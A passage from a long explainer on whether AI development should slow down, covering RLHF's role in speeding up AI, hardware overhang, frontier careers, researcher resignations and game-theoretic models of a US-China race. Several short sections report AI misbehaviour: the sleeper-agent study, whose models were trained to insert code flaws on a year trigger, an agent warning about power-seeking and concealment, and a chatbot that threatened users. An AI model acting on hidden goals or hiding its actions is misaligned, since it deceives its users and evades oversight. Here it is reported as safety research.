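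A careful company also influences the law, and not always towards stricter rules. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary proved to one court that the danger was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving broad powers to a hostile administration, and the company has promised to rewrite part of the bill. But if the most safety-minded company proposes only weak government powers to halt training, its rivals are unlikely to propose stronger ones.

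Outsiders can also get companies to improve by embarrassing them, without building a rival model. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it. 80,000 Hours reports that the company stopped after a public outcry.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic's founders also wanted to build advanced models so that they could study them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an experiment that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, was planning in 2023. He wanted to give a version of Claude a public goal of helping its users and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then apply the usual safety training and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned him that training might remove a crude deception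 because deceiving people is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if this happened, they wouldn't know whether they had failed to make the model deceptive enough.

In January 2024 Hubinger and his colleagues published related experiments in which they trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Someone who had tested only small models would have been too optimistic about safety training. But the researchers deliberately trained the models to deceive, so the experiments don't show how often deception would arise by itself.

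Paul Christiano made a similar discovery at OpenAI. He wanted to test methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, for instance by debating each other. He expected interesting results from one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but the methods needed models about a hundred times larger. This supports the claim that some safety research can't be done without capable models. Christiano also sees it as an argument against his early work, because he could have studied something else while others built the larger models.

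Safety researchers need capable models, but someone else can build them. Mallaby gives the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that found a phrase that made leading models do forbidden things. It told the companies, and they fixed the fault. Researchers inside a company still have advantages, which 80,000 Hours says include stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Their advantage will shrink if companies give outside evaluators the access they have promised.

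*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against joining any frontier company, even to do safety work. It claims that no company has outlined a workable way to align AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. It adds that a binding agreement may stop a researcher from taking an important discovery to another company. This last objection is serious because an alignment discovery helps only if it reaches whoever builds the dangerous system.

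A company could spend a year studying the model it already has before training a better one. The need for capable models to study is therefore a better reason to reach the frontier than to push it further.

### The test case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, shows how hard it can be to separate safety work from capabilities work. The method trains a model in three stages:

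1. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model learns to predict their choices.
3. The original model practises producing outputs that the second model scores highly.

In 2017 Christiano and his colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a human judge compare its attempts about 900 times. It would have been hard to write a formula for a good backflip. Christiano thought people would face the same problem on a larger scale with advanced AI, because they can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it.

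The method also turned out to be commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used RLHF for ChatGPT, whose success set off a rush of investment in AI.

Christiano assessed the consequences of his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and still thought it had been worthwhile. In his view, researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can make progress on harder ones, and they learn more from a real system's failures than from predicting them. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not in the top ten, and guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

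He also denied that RLHF had been essential to ChatGPT. He argued that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought ChatGPT drew so much attention mainly because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that people would soon have found out without it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but largely accepted it once Habryka explained that he was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano still thought the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by only one to four weeks,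 while Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money went more directly into building general AI. Habryka worried even more that Google and Microsoft had begun to race each other.

A few weeks later Habryka cited Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had insulted and threatened its users. He believed Microsoft had trained it on conversations but not used RLHF, and that the chatbot was too erratic to sell as a result. If so, Christiano had underestimated how much RLHF mattered. But Habryka was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, and more training on conversations might have fixed it.

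If each year of speed-up adds one percentage point of risk, a speed-up of one week adds about 0.02 points and one of 16 weeks adds about 0.3. Even if RLHF was entirely responsible for ChatGPT, it reduced risk on balance if it made advanced AI safer by more than the speed-up added. People who think RLHF was a big step towards alignment can believe it did, even using Habryka's figures, while those who think it only makes models look well behaved will consider even 0.02 points too much.

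The harm also depends on which weeks the speed-up removed. Christiano pointed out that few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. If RLHF made the world take notice of AI a week sooner and made dangerous AI arrive a week sooner, the period of serious safety work would be just as long, and the lost week would be one when few people were working on safety. But if the rush of investment sped up dangerous AI more than it sped up public attention, it shortened the period in which most safety work happens. The race Habryka worries about would make this more likely.

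RLHF also has a known weakness. Human judges reward answers that look good to them, including answers with faults they can't see. Christiano acknowledged this in 2023 but expected researchers to study such failures more easily once they had a working system. In his September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he warned that companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical. The rewards for such agents often come from automatic tests instead of human judges, so the problem isn't limited to RLHF, but it does show that a technique developed for safety can become part of a more dangerous one.

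### Would a delay make the next jump larger?

In a February 2023 essay, Sam Altman gave a different reason for moving early. He thought the safest path was for advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because this would reduce the hardware overhang that McAleese also feared. With a large overhang, developers could suddenly train a far more powerful model than any they had studied.

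In this invented example, the computing power available for one training run doubles every year, and a model becomes dangerous at 8 units. Developers could use everything available, or pause at 1 unit and resume in the fourth year. The figures below show how much power they would use in each case.

| Year | No pause | Pause with a sudden end | Pause with a gradual end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
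| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 (dangerous) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 (dangerous) | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 8 (dangerous) |

The pause with a sudden end delays dangerous AI by only one year, and researchers never study the models that would have used 2 and 4 units. This is what Altman feared. The pause with a gradual end delays it by three years and lets researchers study every intermediate model. The overhang is therefore a reason to end a pause slowly, for example by raising a cap on computing power in steps. Governments would have to enforce that cap even as more companies became able to exceed it.

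Christiano makes a similar argument about money. He would prefer that the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion. Developers who have spent little can increase their spending tenfold very quickly, while those who already spend heavily can't. By the same reasoning, the overhang argument gets weaker as companies approach the limits of what they can afford and what chip makers can supply.

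Faster AI also leads to more chips, because investors respond to successful models by funding more chip factories and data centres. Using chips early would leave fewer for later if the supply grew at a fixed rate, but this extra investment makes later jumps larger. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman himself was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production. Someone whose main concern was the overhang would want chip production to slow down.

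### Speeding up protection first

Nick Bostrom proposed a more selective approach in 2002, which he called differential technological development. He argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, such as the defences against engineered viruses mentioned earlier.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this into a programme in November 2023, in reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He called it d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted faster progress on technologies that help people defend themselves without giving anyone power over them. His examples included better ventilation against airborne disease, more secure software and tools that help people check claims online. Most of this work doesn't require a better frontier model, so it adds little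 to the risk of speeding up AI.

This approach fits the difference between computer security and biology that Chan and colleagues describe. Defenders who must manufacture and distribute products need a head start, so speeding up vaccine factories is worth more than speeding up tools that attackers and defenders can use equally quickly.

The main difficulty is deciding which technologies are protective. An AI system that finds software flaws for engineers to fix also finds them for criminals. RLHF looked protective in 2017 but helped start a commercial race five years later. Developers can limit the problem by giving defenders a new tool first, but this works only while the developers control the tool.

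Defensive technology also helps more against some dangers than others. Clean air and secure computers would make it harder for criminals or a moderately capable AI to do great damage, but they might not stop a superintelligence that could find weaknesses nobody had thought of. Buterin seems to have recognised this limit, since in January 2025 he suggested that governments should also prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

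### Taking a job at the frontier

A person can decide whether to join a frontier company without settling the whole dispute. 80,000 Hours recommends judging each job separately. Its guide generally advises against work whose main effect is to accelerate AI while nobody knows how to make it safe. It makes exceptions for jobs in alignment, information security and safety policy, where the reduction in risk may outweigh the speed-up.

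According to the guide, scaling up models accelerates AI the most, and training them further afterwards accelerates it less. That advice dates from August 2024, and companies have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning after the initial training, so the distinction is less useful in 2026.

Employees of AI companies may also come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, and high pay can make it hard to leave. Introducing the revised guide, Koehler (2024) wrote that the previous year's events had made the organisation more concerned about these companies, though it still thought some people should join them.

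In an online discussion, one capabilities researcher at Anthropic thought the work reduced existential risk on balance but saw about a 25% chance that it was "a horrible mistake" and immensely harmful. The researcher also thought capabilities work at other companies was probably quite bad for the world.

Work that has a 75% chance of making AI safer could still increase the risk on average. If it lowers the risk by one unit when the researcher is right, it reduces the risk on average only if it raises the risk by less than three units when the researcher is wrong. Someone who calls the bad case immensely harmful should check that carefully.

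Others in the discussion argued that people who help to build something dangerous bear some responsibility even if they expected it to do good. The researcher replied that ignoring the arguments about risk is a moral failing, but a common one that doesn't make AI employees unusually bad people. This reply is about the employees' character and doesn't show that their work is permissible.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the Foundation. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well.

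The committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. One reader of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* objected that the greatest danger comes before release, when a company trains a model and uses it internally. Another critic resigned from an AI safety organisation over Christiano's appointment to the board, arguing that companies had captured the field and that he would no longer speak frankly about them. A board member's reputation may reassure people who should still be worried, even though he doesn't speed up AI as an engineer does.

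### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, made the opposite choice and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His public message accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and express more fear in private than in the press. The message had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

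Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't understood how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his view that trying to solve alignment at such speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available."

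He criticized the race itself. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to make companies skip steps in the future. He still owned some OpenAI shares, but he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. But four months is a short time in which to judge a company.

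Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. Since both feared AI, their fear doesn't explain why Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. They disagreed about whether working at Anthropic would help.

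The reaction went well beyond the industry. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) counted Christiano among the leading researchers who supported the warning. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* credits Coxon with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay four days later, which fits that account, but he gave other reasons, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The Trump administration became more hostile to effective altruism, the movement Coxon's critics associated with such warnings, and one Defense Department post called for "Americanism, not effective altruism."

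If Anthropic could easily replace Coxon, his departure barely slowed its research. His public message probably mattered more. But few people who resign get as much attention as he did, and later resignations may get less because the public will have already heard the warning.

### Leaving, staying and objecting

80,000 Hours was giving more urgent advice by late 2026. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, asks people who could work on AI safety to apply for several jobs before Christmas, even if they are already doing other important work. She relies partly on Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a foundation that helps fund 80,000 Hours. Zabel recommends influencing AI companies from inside or outside, working on policy that can take effect quickly, or doing safety research that can produce results soon. If only a year is left and changing careers takes three months, someone who starts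 now has nine useful months, and waiting one more month would lose a ninth of them.

The advice to hurry depends on that short deadline. If superintelligence is ten years away, a few months of preparation could easily be worth the delay.

Zabel thinks speaking up may matter more than anything else that people already at frontier companies do there. Wiblin wants more of them to object openly and, if necessary, resign in public. He thinks companies listen because they fear losing staff who conclude they are working for the wrong side. But objecting can be risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026, and Wiblin thought the reasons they were given were weak. The company later referred to a breach of trust but didn't say exactly what it was.

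Employees would be safer if they acted together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that American law protects workers who organise over their working conditions, and these could include whistleblower protection and the number of people on safety teams. Skilled AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because companies can't easily replace them. Employees of different companies might agree to slow down together, since agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies.

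The same scarcity makes it risky to join a frontier company to influence it. The researchers with the most bargaining power are usually those who speed up AI the most, and they reduce the risk only if they are willing to use that power. Rodriguez also expects employees to lose their influence once AI can do their jobs, so the power may not last long. Someone who takes such a job to influence the company should therefore decide beforehand what would make them object and what would make them leave.

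## Does slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

A company that slows down may only make room for a less careful one, and governments have the same worry about each other. If a careless company or an authoritarian state is going to build superintelligence anyway, restraint only changes who builds it. People then face at least as much danger and may end up under a worse government. This race argument resembles the engineer's claim that somebody else would take her job, except that the replacement would do more harm.

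In clips from a podcast by Brookings, a Washington research institute, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the US wants to keep its lead over China, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks's view that the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts." Anthropic wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028 and warns that a close race would be destabilising. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's certainty about this to religious dogma.

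### What the race argument assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking:

1. Somebody can build such AI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
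3. A country's security depends on which state gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

To persuade someone who fears AI itself, people who make this argument must also show that the winner can control what it builds, because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten its makers as much as their rivals. If the rival is careless rather than tyrannical, they must also show that its AI would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than the leader's. And they must show that slowing down would put the lead at risk, since a developer a year ahead can lose a few months and still finish first.

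These assumptions fit into a rough test. Slowing down increases the total risk if

(rise in the rival's chance of winning) × (extra risk if the rival wins) > (risk removed by the extra time)

Suppose each year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, so a six-month slowdown reduces it by half a point. Suppose also that the rival's AI would be 20 points more likely to cause a catastrophe (an invented figure). The slowdown then increases total risk if it raises the rival's chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points. If each year of delay reduced risk by five points instead, the limit would be 12.5. Someone who also fears life under an authoritarian superpower would set a lower limit.

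### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

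In one example, a leader has a capability of 0.8 and a follower has 0.5. Both know these numbers and have an enmity of 1. If the leader took every precaution, its score would be −0.2, and the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. The leader would then have to cut its safety too, and the follower would cut further. They stop when the leader's safety is down to 0.3, because the follower can't beat that even by abandoning all precautions. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

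With an enmity of 0.5 they stop sooner, when the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it accepts defeat, it has a 60% chance of seeing a success worth 0.5. Both prospects are worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by going on. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity:

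s = (c₁ − c₂) / e

A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can therefore take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when capabilities vary at random. The figures below come from their formulas, with each team's capability between 0 and 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
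|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

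More surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has a strong reason to drop precautions. AI companies publish test results and analysts publish estimates of the gap between them, so the real race is closer to the most dangerous column, where teams know each other's capabilities.

The simplified model assumes that teams choose once, agree about the odds, and can't make deals with each other. It also leaves out everyone outside the race, though the disaster would kill them too. But it shows that a careful leader can be dangerous even if it always wins the race, as the better team does in the worked example. The danger there comes from the precautions that team gave up to stay ahead.

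### When the race also makes people rich

Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis, combines this model with Jones's trade-off between economic growth and extinction. Each unit of AI use raises consumption by about 10% and carries about a 1% risk of killing everyone. Someone choosing on behalf of all would use 40 units, which makes people 55 times richer and gives them a 67% chance of survival. (This is the one-in-three risk that Jones arrived at with γ, the measure of risk aversion, at 1.)

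Currie then lets two teams race, with the loser getting 70% of the winner's consumption. If the leader is only 1.8 units ahead, it has to use 139 units before the follower gives up. Consumption grows a millionfold, but the chance of survival falls to 25%. This outcome scores 4.9 on Currie's scale of expected welfare, compared with 6.7 for the best choice and 6 for never using AI. Both teams would be better off if the technology didn't exist, but neither can safely give it up alone. With a lead of at least 3.6 units, the leader could make the best choice and still win.

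The follower eventually gives up because everyone has become so rich that a bit more consumption isn't worth dying for. Currie doubts this would decide a real race, and expects growing danger to deter the follower instead. His estimate of enmity is also rough. He bases it partly on the aftermath of the Second World War, when the victors treated the losers fairly gently. By 1980, Japan's income per person was about 77% of America's. A state with superintelligence might be less generous, or its rivals might expect it to be.

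His second model is more useful for policy. In it, the leader can deter the follower by investing in capabilities, which makes catching up harder, or in safety, which makes losing less frightening. Currie imagines China demanding extra safety measures from the US in exchange for not racing. In this model, precautions weaken the rival's reason to race, even if they also help it catch up, which is the concern behind the race argument.

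### How far behind is China?

In both models, the size of the lead matters. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American work so closely. It calls this close following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

The estimate of the present gap comes mainly from the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the US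 a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

Besides using distillation, followers can draft by buying last year's training data cheaply, reading about methods others have already proved, or stealing secrets. According to the analysis, China therefore probably gains slightly more than 6.5 months from American work.

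These estimates have several weak points:

- Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the true lead may be about two months longer, and the headline figure seems to leave this out.
- The estimate for distillation relies on a few experiments, mostly by the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- Analysts disagree about computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. On the institute's scale, that would be worth about ten months instead of 13.
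- Chinese developers may get more out of each chip. The analysis doubts this, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements.

The gap was also changing as these estimates appeared. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Hiding a model's reasoning gives less protection in programming, because customers can still see the code and the steps the model takes. Chinese models seem closest to American ones in programming, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

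On 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth. Sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said Moonshot might need a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it lost all its foreign computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

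These controls may not work for long. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already building systems with Huawei's chips.

### What would a slowdown do to the gap?

The present gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show what would happen if the US slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that a better question is how large the gap would be during a slowdown. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from the US. If Chinese developers partly follow American ones, they will slow down too, even if they don't want to.

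ChinaTalk's analysis considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits what companies may use, for example by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI in AI research. The analysis predicts that this would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a large cut in computing power sets companies back fewer months than its size suggests.

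If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, as the institute's figures suggest, each of its four doublings is worth about 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half of their computing power would then lose about half of a 6.5-month lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose all of it, unless Chinese developers gained less from copying as the gap narrowed, as they probably would because they can't copy a model that nobody has built.

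In the other kind of slowdown, companies keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Suppose copying released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold every model back for six more months. Chinese developers would wait six months longer for each model they copy, so the balance may hardly change, and the true American lead could even grow. The delay protects the lead because it doesn't slow American research. It reduces the danger from releasing a model too early but does little about the danger from using it inside the company.

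Drafting also weakens the case for speeding up. An American researcher who publishes a better training method, or helps release a more capable model early, also helps Chinese developers. She may add almost all the risk of speeding up while hardly changing who is ahead. The race argument therefore supports tighter security and chip export limits more strongly than most capabilities work, because those measures widen the lead without bringing superintelligence closer.

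### Is China racing?

Chinese companies don't seem to have slowed down by choice since American executives called for pacing in September. The delays that sources described in November came from a chip shortage and obstacles to distillation, and Moonshot was trying to rent more computing power in Europe. The race argument is fairly well supported if it is limited to the claim that Chinese companies will go as fast as they can.

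It is less convincing about the Chinese state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found neither public statements nor investment showed China to be racing towards AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of accepting a lag of a year or two on models while catching up in chip production, and trying to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. A government with that plan is competing hard, but it isn't trying to reach superintelligence first.

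This helps the case for slowing down less than it seems to. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to race towards it or to sign a treaty against it. A frightening model might change their minds. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking skills, the American government responded with something close to compulsory licensing. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will license its first comparable model, lock it down or let the developer release it. Beijing's choice will be much better evidence of whether it would ever slow down than anything either side has said so far.

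### The case against racing

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Two papers argue that this description is wrong. The table shows what a state gets in each version. The numbers are illustrative, and mainly their order matters.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
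|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to the outcome in which both sides race, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They worry about an AI takeover, and also that AI could locate nuclear submarines or disable command systems, leaving a nuclear power unsure it could strike back. A government that feared this might fire first. They also point out that tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use to a government that has already decided not to stop.

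Racing alone may be less valuable because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. A rival could steal the leading model, sabotage the data centre or stay close enough behind to defend itself. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also doubts that the winner would take everything, and notes that the most popular model in the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. That is good evidence about today's products but weak evidence about an AI that could rapidly improve itself.

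Even with these changes, a state that couldn't influence its rival would have no reason to hold back. If the rival held back, racing would leave the state no worse off, and if the rival raced, racing would be worth 1 and restraint 0. The case against racing therefore depends on the state's influence over its rival. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of holding back if the US does, but only a 20% chance if the US races. Restraint is then worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing provokes rivals, but they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

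Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that nobody who accepts the race argument should want to race alone. They start from its own assumption that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage:

- If that is true, nuclear-armed rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.
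- A sudden advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability, and the faster the jump, the harder it is to keep control.
- The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, so a democracy could win the race and lose its democracy.

They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then with their numbers restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9 (about 11%). If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 50%.

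A defender of racing can reply that this view of the danger affects what governments do only if they share it. A leader who thinks AI is easy to control sees a prisoner's dilemma, even if that belief is wrong. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the US holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the US. The US considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares most about its own survival will go ahead. To change its mind, an agreement would have to cut the 20% risk to below 10%.

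### Slowing within the lead

A country that wants to slow down can do so alone, promise to do so if its rival does, or negotiate an agreement. Slowing down alone needs nobody's consent, so it can start at once. Amodei supports this but thinks that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, rivals would pull ahead. If each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, using up a lead of six to seven months would lower it by about half a point. In practice a government would have to stop earlier, since it can't measure its lead exactly.

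Parrack thinks the US can slow down without losing its lead because its real advantage is its chips, not a few months of research. A country that limits its research but keeps its chips can speed up again later, and each chip will become more useful as AI improves, because the chips can run more AI researchers and workers. He considers several ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its computing power when American companies can't, or export controls failing during the slowdown.

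However, the lead may never seem large enough. When the researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. In practice, she writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better." She argues that people who fear losing the lead keep finding new evidence for their fear, such as China's electricity supply, even though it can't make up for the country's shortage of advanced chips. Anyone who says the US needs a lead before it can slow down should therefore say in advance how many months would be enough.

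Widening the lead can also increase enmity, which can cancel the safety gained. Currie recommends that the US refuse to sell chips to China and reduce enmity between the two countries, but Chinese leaders may well see the chip controls as hostile. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that doubles both its lead and the enmity is no safer than before.

### Promising to slow down if others do

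The US could avoid the danger of slowing down alone by offering to limit frontier training for as long as China does the same. If China refused, the US would lose nothing and would learn something about whether China intends to race. Someone who says China is the only reason to hurry should be glad to make this offer. Refusing to make it suggests some other motive, such as profit or a wish to dominate.

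The pledge is hard to make believable. Katzke and Futerman say that a government has some reason to keep a public promise, because breaking it would damage its reputation. But they don't think any realistic promise could bind a state that believed its survival was at stake. Each side would need a way to check what the other was doing, so a serious conditional pledge soon leads to negotiations over inspections.

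### Negotiating first

An international agreement could allow a delay of years instead of months. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. The agreement would still need inspections, and states often reject arms control because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than most military technology, since training it would require enormous data centres that a state could keep separate from its military computers. Inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

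Imperfect inspections can work if both sides fear a race enough. Inspections are also compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because inspectors can check whether a state is obeying a limit without publishing how capable its models are.

An alternative to inspections is the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that came close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but they worry that if projects were well defended, missiles would be the only workable threat. A government that misjudged what was happening in a data centre could then start a war.

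Lifland sets out the AI Futures Project's case for putting negotiation first. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He therefore argues that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build such AI first and that developers can make it safe.

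Pausing first is a gamble because the talks would use up the lead that the US would need if they failed. If the talks took six months and Chinese developers kept working, a six- or seven-month lead might be almost gone. The US could reduce this danger by keeping its chip controls during the talks and setting a deadline in advance. A conditional pledge would put the lead at less risk, but it would do less to show that the US was willing to give something up.

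If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the US to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Someone who accepts every premise of the race argument could support the same fallback, because the argument only justifies going fast enough to stay ahead of a rival.

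## Do AI companies count the risk they add when they decide how fast to go?

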